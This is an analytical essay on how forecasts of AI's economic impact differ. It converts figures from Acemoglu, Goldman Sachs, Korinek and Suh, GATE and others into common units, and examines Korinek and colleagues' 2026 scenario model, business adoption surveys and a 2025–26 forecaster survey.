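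OpenAI's September figures show that research activity can grow much faster than research progress. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of time from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) for every workday of human labour. If an hour of an agent's time were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, research input would have more than quadrupled. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures. Planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

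The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the harder programming tasks involved in running finished models. In Benjamin Jones's framework, the failure rate matters more because the work that AI does badly sets the limit. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become one such limit at Anthropic.

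### From AI research to the wider economy

Most of these measurements are of research input, the *R* in the idea production function, and show AI's contribution rising quickly from a low base. They provide much less evidence about *r*, which determines whether progress would keep accelerating by itself. To estimate *r*, researchers would need to know how much each increase in effort improved the models, and how much of the improvement came from extra chips.

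The measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI also cover only AI companies. All research and development, including AI research, makes up about 3 percent of the economy. Faster AI research can raise GDP in two main ways. Other firms can use the better models in their own work, and the gain then depends on how widely they adopt them. Researchers in fields such as medicine and energy can also use the models to make discoveries, but this depends on laboratories, trials and factories that Anthropic and OpenAI do not measure. A doubling in the pace of AI progress could bring forward the larger savings per task that Acemoglu leaves out, but it would not by itself double growth in other parts of the economy.

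Even an acceleration far smaller than a singularity would matter. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards would be about 50 times today's level after 150 years. But if ideas keep getting harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimated, research input would have to grow by about 8 percent a year over that period, instead of 5.6 percent. AI would have to keep adding to research throughout to sustain even this modest rise in growth.

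## How do public comparisons mix the two?

Economists, AI researchers and journalists often list forecasts for AI tools beside forecasts for transformative AI as rival answers to the same question. Most of them disclose somewhere that the forecasts assume different kinds of AI. Fewer convert the figures to the same unit, so a reader who compares the printed numbers directly can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

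### What the comparisons disclose

Acemoglu opens *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* with experts who think AGI could be near. He then turns to forecasts he considers more grounded, from Goldman Sachs and the consultancy McKinsey, and compares his own estimate with them. Acemoglu's (2024) Fortune column, *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, makes the same comparison for a wider audience. In it, he dismisses the prospect of rapid progress towards machines that can do everything people do. He also says that Goldman and McKinsey might be far too optimistic in forecasting that AI will add 7 percent to world GDP over the next decade and 3 to 4 percentage points to annual growth until 2040, respectively. He estimates that AI will add 0.5 to 0.6 percent to US TFP and about 1 percent to US GDP within ten years.

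In the column, Acemoglu writes that his estimate is based on AI's current trajectory and capabilities, and that it could be wrong if models get much better. But he doesn't mention that the figures he compares are a world total, an annual rate and two US totals. He also leaves out that McKinsey's figure covers other automation technologies, which his paper does note. Cunningham lists McKinsey's estimate for generative AI alone as 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

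O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) put four growth forecasts on one chart of world GDP per person in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. The highest is from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The others, in descending order, are from Korinek and Suh, Goldman Sachs, and Acemoglu. A fifth line, for human extinction, drops to zero in 2031. O'Neill and colleagues explain that the forecasts differ largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. Their supplement documents every conversion behind the chart, which is more than most other comparisons disclose.

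Cunningham's table has a column for the growth that AI adds each year, with +0.07 percent for Acemoglu, +18 percent for Korinek and Suh, and +30 percent for GATE. The notes under the table give each forecast's assumptions and horizon, but anyone who copies only the column leaves them out. AI Frontiers charts many of the same forecasts as paths for US GDP, but acknowledges in the caption that some of them were not about US GDP.

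Some commentators distinguish between the two kinds of AI. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) points out that most forecasts from banks and consultancies do not assume AGI, and that the optimistic ones imply GDP growth of about 3 percent a year, not 30 percent.

### Ten-year totals and annual rates

In the 2023 report that gave Goldman's 1.5 points a year for US labour productivity, Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani also estimated that generative AI could eventually raise world GDP by 7 percent. The 7 looks larger than the 1.5, but it is a total, and the formula for converting a total into an annual rate is

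annual rate = (1 + total)^(1/years) − 1

A rise of 7 percent over ten years is about 0.7 percent a year. Growth of 1.5 percent a year compounds to 16 percent over ten years, more than twice as much.

Estimates for the rest of the world explain only part of that difference. Goldman Sachs expects similar effects in other major developed markets and 0.7 to 1.3 points a year in most emerging ones. Those rates compound to between 7 and 14 percent, so a world average should be above 7 percent. The National (2023) later reported the bank's world estimate as 7 to 13 percent, and the top of that range fits the country figures better. GDP could also rise by less than productivity if some workers displaced by AI stay out of work.

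People who quote Goldman's report often leave out the words "eventually" and "following widespread adoption". Acemoglu's column, for example, gives the period for the 7 percent as "over the next decade", but Goldman's ten years start only after widespread adoption, which may be a long time away.

Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*, written for MIT's business school, lists Goldman's estimate of 7 percent, or $7 trillion, beside a McKinsey estimate of $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year. If $7 trillion is 7 percent of world GDP, McKinsey's estimate is 17 to 26 percent. The article also lists an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect almost 40 percent of jobs. This figure measures exposure to AI, and estimating growth from it requires adding adoption and cost savings.

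A comparison in AI Frontiers instead makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. It describes a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu's 0.71 percent and Korinek's 18 percent, but the first is a ten-year total and the second is an annual rate. With both as annual rates, the ratio is about 250.

### Productivity, GDP and added growth

AI Frontiers also compares a TFP estimate with a GDP estimate in that example. Acemoglu's own GDP estimate goes up to 1.56 percent, more than twice his TFP figure.

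The article also contrasts Goldman's 1.5 percent a year with OECD models that "barely break 0.5%", and attributes the gap to different views of how quickly institutions can absorb AI. But Goldman's figure is for labour productivity, while the OECD's is for TFP. The OECD's economists estimate the equivalent labour productivity gain at 0.4 to 0.9 points. Using labour productivity for both forecasts narrows the gap from 0.9 points to 0.6 at the top of the OECD's range.

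Writers also confuse the growth that AI adds with total growth. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is the total growth rate of their model economy. Without AGI, that economy would grow by about 2 percent, so AI adds 16 percentage points, not the 18 in Cunningham's table. GATE's 30 percent is also a total. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, so AI adds about 27 points.

This correction hardly matters for the highest forecasts, but it can greatly change how a modest one should be read. AEI's 3 percent is total growth and implies that AI adds a little over one point. McKinsey's 3 to 4 points, as given in Acemoglu's column, are added to the growth that would have happened anyway, which makes total growth 5 or 6 percent. The two forecasts would seem to agree if a reader saw only "3 percent" for each.

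### The United States and the world

AI is likely to raise output more where more people do office work, so an estimate for the United States is probably too high for the world. O'Neill and colleagues nevertheless apply Acemoglu's US estimate to world GDP per person. They convert the midpoint of his GDP range, 1.25 percent over ten years, into an extra 0.12 percentage points of annual growth. By their description, the Goldman line returns to its old growth rate after 2035, but the Acemoglu line keeps the extra 0.12 points. By 2050 the Acemoglu line would be about 3 percent above trend, though Acemoglu estimated a gain for only ten years. That difference would be too small to notice on a chart where Aschenbrenner's line reaches roughly 490 times its 2025 level.

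AI Frontiers converts in the other direction and applies GATE's growth rate for the world to the United States. This step appears to produce its headline figure, a gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars between the forecasts by 2035. Suppose US GDP is $31 trillion in 2026 and then grows by either 30 percent or 2.1 percent a year. Cumulative GDP over the ten years from 2026 to 2035 would differ by about $980 trillion between the two cases, while GDP in 2035 alone would differ by less than $300 trillion. Epoch AI did not forecast either amount, since GATE models world output.

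### Scenarios quoted as predictions

Converting a prediction and a scenario to the same units does not make them comparable. When it announced *GATE*, Epoch AI advised readers not to treat the results as precise quantitative predictions. It reported growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average, or 6 to 60 percent a year. The 30 percent figure that people quote is one result in this range, produced with the default settings.

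In the remark that Cunningham quotes, Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, gave two reasons for not expecting US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years: "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer", and the model itself could be wrong. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* introduced him in 2025 as convinced that explosive growth will come, but with timelines of 2045 or later. A table that lists GATE's 30 percent as Epoch AI's forecast therefore attributes to GATE's lead author a view about timing that he rejected.

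Low and middling figures can be conditional too. Cunningham's table lists the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, at +2.5 percent a year. Economists there assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, based on estimates by Goldman and by Baily and colleagues, and calculated that GDP would be almost 30 percent higher after ten years. The BIS figure is therefore not independent support for Goldman's forecast.

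Aschenbrenner wrote that growth of 30 percent a year "could" happen by the end of the decade. To plot that possibility as a line, O'Neill and colleagues had to represent it as 30 percent growth every year from 2028 to 2050.

### Korinek and Suh's two growth rates

Reports of Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario give very different growth rates. Cunningham's table gives 18 percent a year. A month earlier, in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) read the same scenario as a tripling of GDP in 15 years, which is 7.6 percent a year. Describing it as a doubling in ten years gives 7.2 percent.

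In the paper, 18 percent is the annual growth rate after full automation, which takes 20 years. Korinek and Suh don't state an average for the first ten years, but solving the model with their parameters gives a little over 8 percent a year. Machines can do 61 percent of tasks at the start and 80 percent by year ten. Output by then is about 2.2 times its starting level, so "a doubling in ten years" is a fair summary of the first decade.

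Applying 18 percent annual growth from the first year would multiply output by 5.2 in ten years, more than twice what the model gives. AI Frontiers' chart ends in 2035, so it covers only years before the scenario reaches full automation. O'Neill and colleagues handle this better by letting growth rise linearly to 18 percent in 2045, so output grows by about 80 percent in the first ten years and slightly more than triples in 15.

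Cunningham's table also lists a fall in wages of about 85 percent for the baseline, but wages in the baseline end about 64 percent below their starting level. The 85 percent figure comes from a separate example in the paper, in which capital is fixed at ten times the supply of labour and the elasticity between tasks is 0.2.

### Eight forecasts in one unit

The table converts eight forecasts into percentage points that AI adds to annual growth. It subtracts 2 percentage points from Korinek and Suh's growth rates and 3 from GATE's. Gains in labour productivity equal gains in GDP only if people work as many hours as they would have without AI.

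| Forecast | AI assumed | Outcome and place | Horizon | Conditional? | Often quoted as | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tools that make some tasks cheaper | US GDP | Ten years | Only on the kind of AI | 0.66 or 0.71 percent (TFP) | 0.09–0.16 |
| Arnon | Generative AI tools | US GDP | To 2035 | Only on the kind of AI | 1.5 percent | 0.15 |
| OECD | Generative AI tools | US labour productivity | Ten years | Partly: a range of scenarios | 0.25–0.6 points (TFP) | 0.4–0.9 |
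| Hatzius and colleagues, world | Generative AI tools | World GDP | Ten years | Yes, on wide adoption | 7 percent | 0.7 |
| Hatzius and colleagues, US | Generative AI tools | US labour productivity | Ten years after wide adoption | Yes, on wide adoption | 1.5 points | 1.5 |
| Baily and colleagues | Generative AI tools in all cognitive work | US output | First ten of 20 years | Yes, an illustration | 18 percent | 2.7 |
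| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | Machines that can do all tasks within 20 years | Output of a model economy | First ten years; after year 20 | Yes, on full automation | 18 percent | About 6; then 16 |
| *GATE*, default settings | Machines that can eventually do all tasks | World output | The year 2035 | Yes, on full automation being possible | 30 percent | About 27 |

After conversion, the forecasts for AI tools still range from 0.09 to 2.7 points, a factor of about 30, so unit errors don't fully explain why economists disagree about these tools. The two transformative AI models give higher figures, but both depend on a condition that the other six forecasts don't include.

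### What a government would get wrong

Two forecasts in the table give a figure of 1.5 for the United States, but Arnon's is a total by 2035 and Goldman's is an annual addition. In a country with GDP of $1 trillion that grows by 2 percent a year without AI and collects 30 percent of GDP in tax, extra tax revenue after ten years would be about $5 billion a year under Arnon's forecast and about $57 billion under Goldman's. If Arnon's forecast were right but the finance ministry had read it as an annual addition and committed the larger sum, the budget would fall short by about 4 percent of GDP a year.

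AI Frontiers warns of a debt crisis if governments borrow against explosive growth that never comes. It also warns that transformative AI would overwhelm unemployment systems and retraining programmes if governments had planned for modest growth.

A ministry could also get the second case wrong by putting a higher growth rate into its usual budget model, which would normally assume that tax on wages rises with output. In Korinek and Suh's baseline, wages fall by almost two-thirds, so a pension system that relies on payroll taxes would lose the same share of its income per worker while the country became far richer. The fall in wages is less certain than the growth, but a government that uses this model to forecast growth should also plan for lower wages.

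Averaging the forecasts does not solve the problem. Suppose a ministry gives Korinek and Suh's baseline a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expects growth of 2 percent. Its average forecast would put output 32 percent higher after ten years. A budget based on that average would overestimate output by about 8 percent in nine cases out of ten and underestimate it by 40 percent in the tenth. The ministry would be safer basing its budget on forecasts for AI tools and preparing a separate plan for machines that replace workers, including ways to raise more tax from capital. Governments already collect some of the data they could use to decide when to switch. AI Frontiers suggests watching wages by occupation and surveys of how deeply firms in regulated fields such as health care have adopted AI.

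## Which assumptions lead from one forecast to the other?

The model that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 can produce a gain about as small as Acemoglu's or growth of 15 percent a year. Only the inputs change, so the model shows which assumptions separate the two results. The model comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, which earns more when people use more AI. One of its starting values comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. But Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, and they publish their equations, so a sceptic can change any input and calculate the result.

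### Three inputs, multiplied together

For small gains, the model reduces to the rule behind Acemoglu's estimate, Hulten's theorem:

rise in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × adoption × gain per task

Labour's share is 60 percent in every scenario. The other three inputs are assumptions about AI at the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues measure the gain per task as a natural logarithm. A gain of 0.30 means work done with AI is 35 percent more productive, 0.45 means it is 57 percent more productive, and 0.80 means it is a little over twice as productive.

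| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Extreme divided by modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent | 2.5 |
| Adoption on those tasks | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent | 3 |
| Gain per task, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| Rise in TFP by 2030 | 0.7 percent | 3.2 percent | 14.4 percent | 20 |

In the modest scenario, the gain is 0.6 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or about 0.7 percent. Acemoglu gets 0.66 percent by a similar calculation. He estimates that AI changes 4.6 percent of the economy's work, and in the modest scenario AI does 4 percent of the work that people used to do without it. The main difference is that his gain takes ten years, while the modest scenario reaches its gain by 2030.

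The three inputs contribute about equally to the twentyfold gap between the modest and extreme scenarios. Raising just one from its modest to its extreme value increases the TFP gain from 0.7 percent to about 2 percent, and raising two increases it to 5 or 6 percent. A forecast of very large gains from AI in cognitive work therefore requires optimistic assumptions about what AI can do, how quickly people take it up and how much it helps them.

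The evidence for the three inputs differs in quality. Korinek and colleagues base the share of tasks on exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which Acemoglu also used, and take values from the low end, the middle and near the high end. Their adoption figures, however, are assumptions. They note that people have taken up language models quickly but earlier technologies usually spread much more slowly.

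The starting value for the gain per task comes from field trials and the experience of leading firms. In the extreme scenario it rises to 0.80, half of the 1.6 that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude. A gain of 1.6 would mean people work about five times as fast. That is probably too high for the average task, because people tend to use chatbots for work that chatbots do well.

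The public disagrees most about this third input. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues had a polling firm ask 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI by 2030. The middle half of the answers ran from 20 to 59 percent for the share of tasks and from 22 to 61 percent for adoption, a factor of about three for both. For the gain per task, they ran from 0.09 to 1.02, a factor of eleven. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to at least halve the time. The typical respondent's answers imply GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

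### From productivity to GDP

Solving the full model gives TFP gains of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent, slightly less than multiplication gives. The GDP gains are much larger, at 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent. The standard growth model, in which GDP rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share, would give GDP gains of about 1.2, 5 and 23 percent, and automation accounts for the difference.

If AI helps a lawyer review contracts faster, the firm still needs the lawyer. If AI reviews the contracts by itself, somebody has to pay for a data centre to do the work, and the lawyer can do something else. Augmentation and automation can save the same amount per contract, but automation requires more capital, which raises output further because the economy has more machines for the same number of people.

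Korinek and colleagues assume that in the modest scenario, half of AI's work is automation, and one new task appears for people for every two that AI automates. In the substantial scenario, three-quarters of AI's work is automation, and one new task appears for every four automated. In the extreme scenario, 90 percent is automation, and no new tasks appear. Net of the new tasks, machines take over 1 percent, 7 percent and 27 percent of the work that people did before in the three scenarios, respectively.

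Demand for machines raises the return on capital from 6.5 percent a year to 6.6, 7.0 and 8.3 percent in the three scenarios. Investors therefore supply more capital, and the capital stock ends up 2.3, 13.8 and 56.3 percent larger than it would have been without AI. But unemployment, which lowers output, reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario because displaced office workers take a long time to find jobs in other occupations.

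The table breaks down the GDP gains using standard growth accounting, which weights capital and labour by their shares of income. The parts compound, so they do not add up exactly to the total, and the two middle rows are approximate.

| Contribution to GDP in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher TFP | +0.7 percent | +3.1 percent | +13.4 percent |
| More capital | +0.9 percent | +5.6 percent | +24 percent |
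| Higher unemployment | −0.1 percent | −0.5 percent | −4.5 percent |
| Total | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |

More than half of the GDP gain in every scenario therefore depends on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the return on capital before depreciation. They acknowledge that this requires more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that most of the new capital will be computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two with money from investors worldwide. If capital responded only a third as strongly, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, the GDP gain would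 be 43 percent.

The growth rates that people quote from the model, 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent, cover only the twelve months before January 2030. From mid-2026 to that date, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 40 percent, or about 10 percent a year. Growth is fastest at the end because the model multiplies AI's reach by its adoption, and both follow S-shaped curves that are still steep in 2030. Even the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent would be faster than the best year of the dot-com boom, when US GDP grew by 4.7 percent.

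### What the model cannot reach

We cannot tell from Korinek and colleagues' model whether growth of 15 percent would last. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 percent of US workers. Robots do not improve quickly enough in the model to matter, which is largely why the simulations stop in 2030.

The ceiling formula for workers who move shows how much further output could grow. Suppose AI eventually did all cognitive work for free, everyone moved to the remaining jobs, and investors supplied all the capital anyone wanted at today's return. With the model's elasticity of 0.5, people would still do 37.6 percent of the tasks they used to do, and output would be about seven times what it would have been without AI. An economy that kept growing at the extreme scenario's 2030 pace would reach that ceiling by the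 early 2040s. In practice growth would slow sooner, because AI would never be free and many office workers would not become builders or nurses. The extreme scenario therefore describes a very large and very fast level effect.

Research adds almost nothing by 2030. The model sets the research budget as a share of GDP, so an economy that is a third larger spends about a third more on research. Because ideas get harder to find, that extra spending would raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent, and this would take decades. By 2030 the stock is 0.07 percent larger in the modest scenario and 0.6 percent larger in the extreme one.

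This is probably too low, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge. New ideas in their model make workers more productive but do not improve AI. If AI helped to build better AI, the effect would appear in the gain per task, which Korinek and colleagues choose themselves. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers try out the model, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Readers can therefore use the model to work out what would follow from much faster AI research, but not to decide whether to expect it.

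The same page lists criticisms from economists who reviewed a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was too low given the existing data. More than one argued that Korinek and colleagues underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### What sustained explosive growth also requires

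Getting from the extreme scenario to decades of 30 percent annual growth requires additional kinds of assumptions, rather than larger values for the same inputs.

| | Modest scenario | Extreme scenario | Sustained explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | A fifth of the work people do | Half of it, all cognitive | Nearly all of it, including physical work |
| Adoption | 20 percent | 60 percent | Nearly complete |
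| Machines | 2 percent more capital | 56 percent more capital | Cheap enough to multiply quickly |
| Research | Almost no effect by 2030 | Almost no effect by 2030 | Better AI helps to make AI and other machines better still |

The transformative forecast requires robots that can do physical work. Anthropic gives bathing a patient as an example of a task that AI cannot do. As long as people have to bathe patients, lay pipes and repair roofs, those tasks remain weak links that limit growth. Progress in language models is only indirect evidence about when robots will be able to do them, because a robot also needs hands that are strong, gentle and affordable.

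The machines would also have to be cheap relative to what they produce. In the extreme scenario, an extra dollar of capital raises output by only about 13 cents a year. Full automation would raise that figure, because extra machines would no longer need workers. But by the *AK* equation, growth of 30 percent a year with a saving rate of 25 percent would require machines that produce about five times as much per dollar as today's capital.

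Research feedback could make machines that cheap, and could also produce the robots. If machines are already cheap, the economy can grow fast without this feedback, but growth cannot keep accelerating unless technology improves. Davidson and co-authors model the feedback, which Korinek and colleagues leave out.

These assumptions are linked, because someone who expects AI to transform research has a reason to expect better robots and cheaper machines too. If each of the three had a one-in-two chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. If transforming research would also lead to the other two, that chance would be close to one in two. Much of the difference between forecasters who accept the same growth model could therefore come from whether they expect AI to transform research.

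### Where the economy was in 2026

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026: AI affects 14 percent of the work people do, and people use it for 10 percent of that work, so it is involved in 1.4 percent of all work. By 2030, that share has to almost triple to reach the modest scenario, grow almost ninefold to reach the substantial one, and grow 21-fold to reach the extreme one.

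Neither starting value is a direct measurement. The 14 percent is the share of working time that goes to tasks for which people already use Claude substantially, with a task counting half if Claude only assists. It is low in some ways, since it leaves out lightly used tasks and relies on data from late 2025. But the 2030 figures come from ratings of what AI could do, a broader standard than what people already use it for, so part of the rise from 14 percent to 20, 30 or 50 percent comes from the change in definition.

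Korinek and colleagues based the 10 percent figure for adoption on judgement. They started from the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. They chose a lower figure because a firm that uses AI may use it for only a few tasks, and only some of the time. If the true figure in mid-2026 was already 20 percent, adoption could not rise before 2030 in the modest scenario.

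Newer surveys show rapid growth in businesses' use of AI. When the Census Bureau first asked in September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025 the figure was about 10 percent. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. Under the broader question, use rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

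That is growth of about 50 percent a year. If the share of exposed work done with AI rose at the same pace from 10 percent in mid-2026, it would reach about 40 percent by the start of 2030, the figure in the substantial scenario. The comparison is loose because the survey counts firms, while the model uses the share of work. If a company's staff go from using AI once a week to using it all day, the survey's total doesn't change.

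Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six successive surveys and found that 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 23 percent of firms with one to four. The next figures may be harder to compare with these because on October 19 the Census Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its questions, as a result of an executive order.

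Other counts are much higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. Yet the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Measuring adoption as 69 percent instead of a figure near 4 percent would change a forecast more than 17-fold.

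Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three, much closer to the modest scenario than to the substantial one. In the Census survey, 95.7 percent of firms reported in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not affected their employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok notes that the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

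National statistics do not show a clear break either. US productivity growth was respectable, but it did not rise along with adoption. Labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but single quarters are erratic. The rate was 5.2 percent in the same quarter a year earlier, and productivity rose only 2.1 percent over the four quarters between them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That was slower than the 2.8 percent in the year to the end of 2025, a preliminary figure from the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Growth for whole years fell from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*.

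### Why small effects so far fit both paths

Given the model's starting values, a large effect by now would be surprising. Multiplying them gives a total TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent by mid-2026, depending on the gain per task. Extra capital might double or triple the effect on GDP. Even then, the effect would add only a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth over about two years. Productivity growth changed by 0.8 points between 2024 and 2025, so the statistics could not reliably show an AI effect this small even if every input were right.

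The extreme scenario also looks unremarkable at first. The table shows the model's curves up to the start of 2028, two years before the simulations end.

| Scenario | People's work done with AI, start of 2028 | Same, start of 2030 | Rise in TFP, start of 2028 | Same, start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.2 percent | 4 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Substantial | 3.9 percent | 12 percent | 0.9 percent | 3.1 percent |
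| Extreme | 7.5 percent | 30 percent | 2.7 percent | 13.4 percent |

About four-fifths of the extreme scenario's TFP gain arrives in its final two years. The model predicts a quiet economy in 2026 in every scenario, so seeing one would do little to show which scenario is right.

*AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes another reason early data might mislead, a "J-curve" in which firms first have to reorganise work, retrain staff and rebuild their software around a new technology. Most of the benefits arrive later, so productivity can stay flat or dip before it rises. Productivity would also stay flat if AI affected too little of the economy's valuable work, and existing research cannot yet establish which explanation is right. The J-curve is a reasonable account of past technologies, but it can be used to excuse disappointing results for a long time, so it needs to come with a prediction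 of when the gains should appear.

In the model's extreme scenario, AI's share of work grows more than fivefold between mid-2026 and the start of 2028, compared with about 1.6-fold in the modest scenario. TFP is also more than 2 percent higher by then in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, which should be large enough to notice. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities, its spread and its productivity gains are growing. Axios adds that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs. A recession would affect measures of how much work people do with AI less than it would affect GDP, but no official survey yet measures that share directly.

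### Verschuere and Cameron's single framework

Verschuere and Cameron have also tried to replace separate forecasts with one model. They argue that economists usually estimate growth, jobs and prices separately, and that the resulting forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. They work for Liminal Capital, a trading firm that may hold investments in AI companies, and disclose that they could benefit if those investments rise.

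Verschuere and Cameron's main input is "workflow completeness", the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete from start to finish. They combine it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person still has to do a fifth of a job, the whole job can go at most five times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. This is the ceiling formula with an elasticity of zero. They estimate that AI can automate about 12 percent of construction, 68 percent of information, technology and finance, and 75 percent of customer service.

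They then divide AI's progress towards these limits into four speeds: how fast AI becomes able to do tasks, how fast firms give staff the tools, how fast firms redesign work around them, and how fast AI goes from helping workers to replacing them. Separating these speeds is more useful than giving a single adoption figure. Buying a tool takes much less time than reorganising a company, which explains how most firms can have AI while nine in ten executives see no effect.

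Verschuere and Cameron forecast that AI will add about $1.5 trillion to annual US output within five years and $2 trillion in the long run, or roughly 5 and 6.5 percent of GDP. Those gains fall between the ones in Korinek and colleagues' modest and substantial scenarios. But Verschuere and Cameron expect AI to eliminate about 20 million jobs in the long run, while Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario removes about 4 million cognitive jobs by 2030. Only their extreme scenario removes about 20 million, and GDP is 32 percent higher in that scenario. The two forecasts cover different periods, and some displaced workers would find other jobs. Even so, a forecast with so many lost jobs and so little extra output needs an explanation of what the displaced workers do next.

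They also find much larger effects to date. By their estimate, the sectors most exposed to AI are already 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, and output is $642 billion above its earlier trend, about 2 percent of GDP. Exposure to AI accounts for roughly 70 percent of the differences in productivity gains between sectors. This is a strong correlation, but information, technology and finance differ from construction in many other ways. For example, technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would raise output per worker even without AI. The executives' reports of no effect are another reason for caution.

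Verschuere and Cameron's framework cannot connect the low forecasts with the high ones, because its limits do not rise as AI improves. They reason that better software does not affect physical work, legal responsibility or personal relationships. This is plausible for the next five years, but over a longer period they have to assume that robots will not learn construction work and that regulators will never let a machine make a final diagnosis. Both assumptions are among the main points in dispute between people who expect a gain of a few percent and people who expect explosive growth.

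## Do forecasters agree once they picture the same AI?

The evidence so far suggests that they agree only partly. Cunningham collected forecasts from both sides and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In this view, many economists in effect assume that AI will not improve much further, while people at AI companies expect it to improve enormously. If the two groups agreed about how much AI will improve, they would mostly agree about growth. Karger and colleagues tested this idea by giving forecasters the same description of future AI, and most of the disagreement remained.

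Published forecasts fit Cunningham's explanation well, since Acemoglu wrote about AI tools and Korinek and Suh wrote about machines that can do everything. But these authors chose which AI to write about, so their papers can't show what Acemoglu would forecast for the machines Korinek and Suh describe.

### Karger and colleagues' survey

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered five groups: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. Most results combine the two AI groups into 52 AI experts. Respondents took eight hours on average to answer the questions, and only about 3 percent of the experts invited finished. Only two of the economists came from a list of especially well-known ones, such as Nobel laureates, so the results may not represent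 the field's most prominent members.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory.

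An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. They expected ordinary growth even though they did not assume that AI would stop improving, which is a problem for Cunningham's explanation. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual US GDP growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress.

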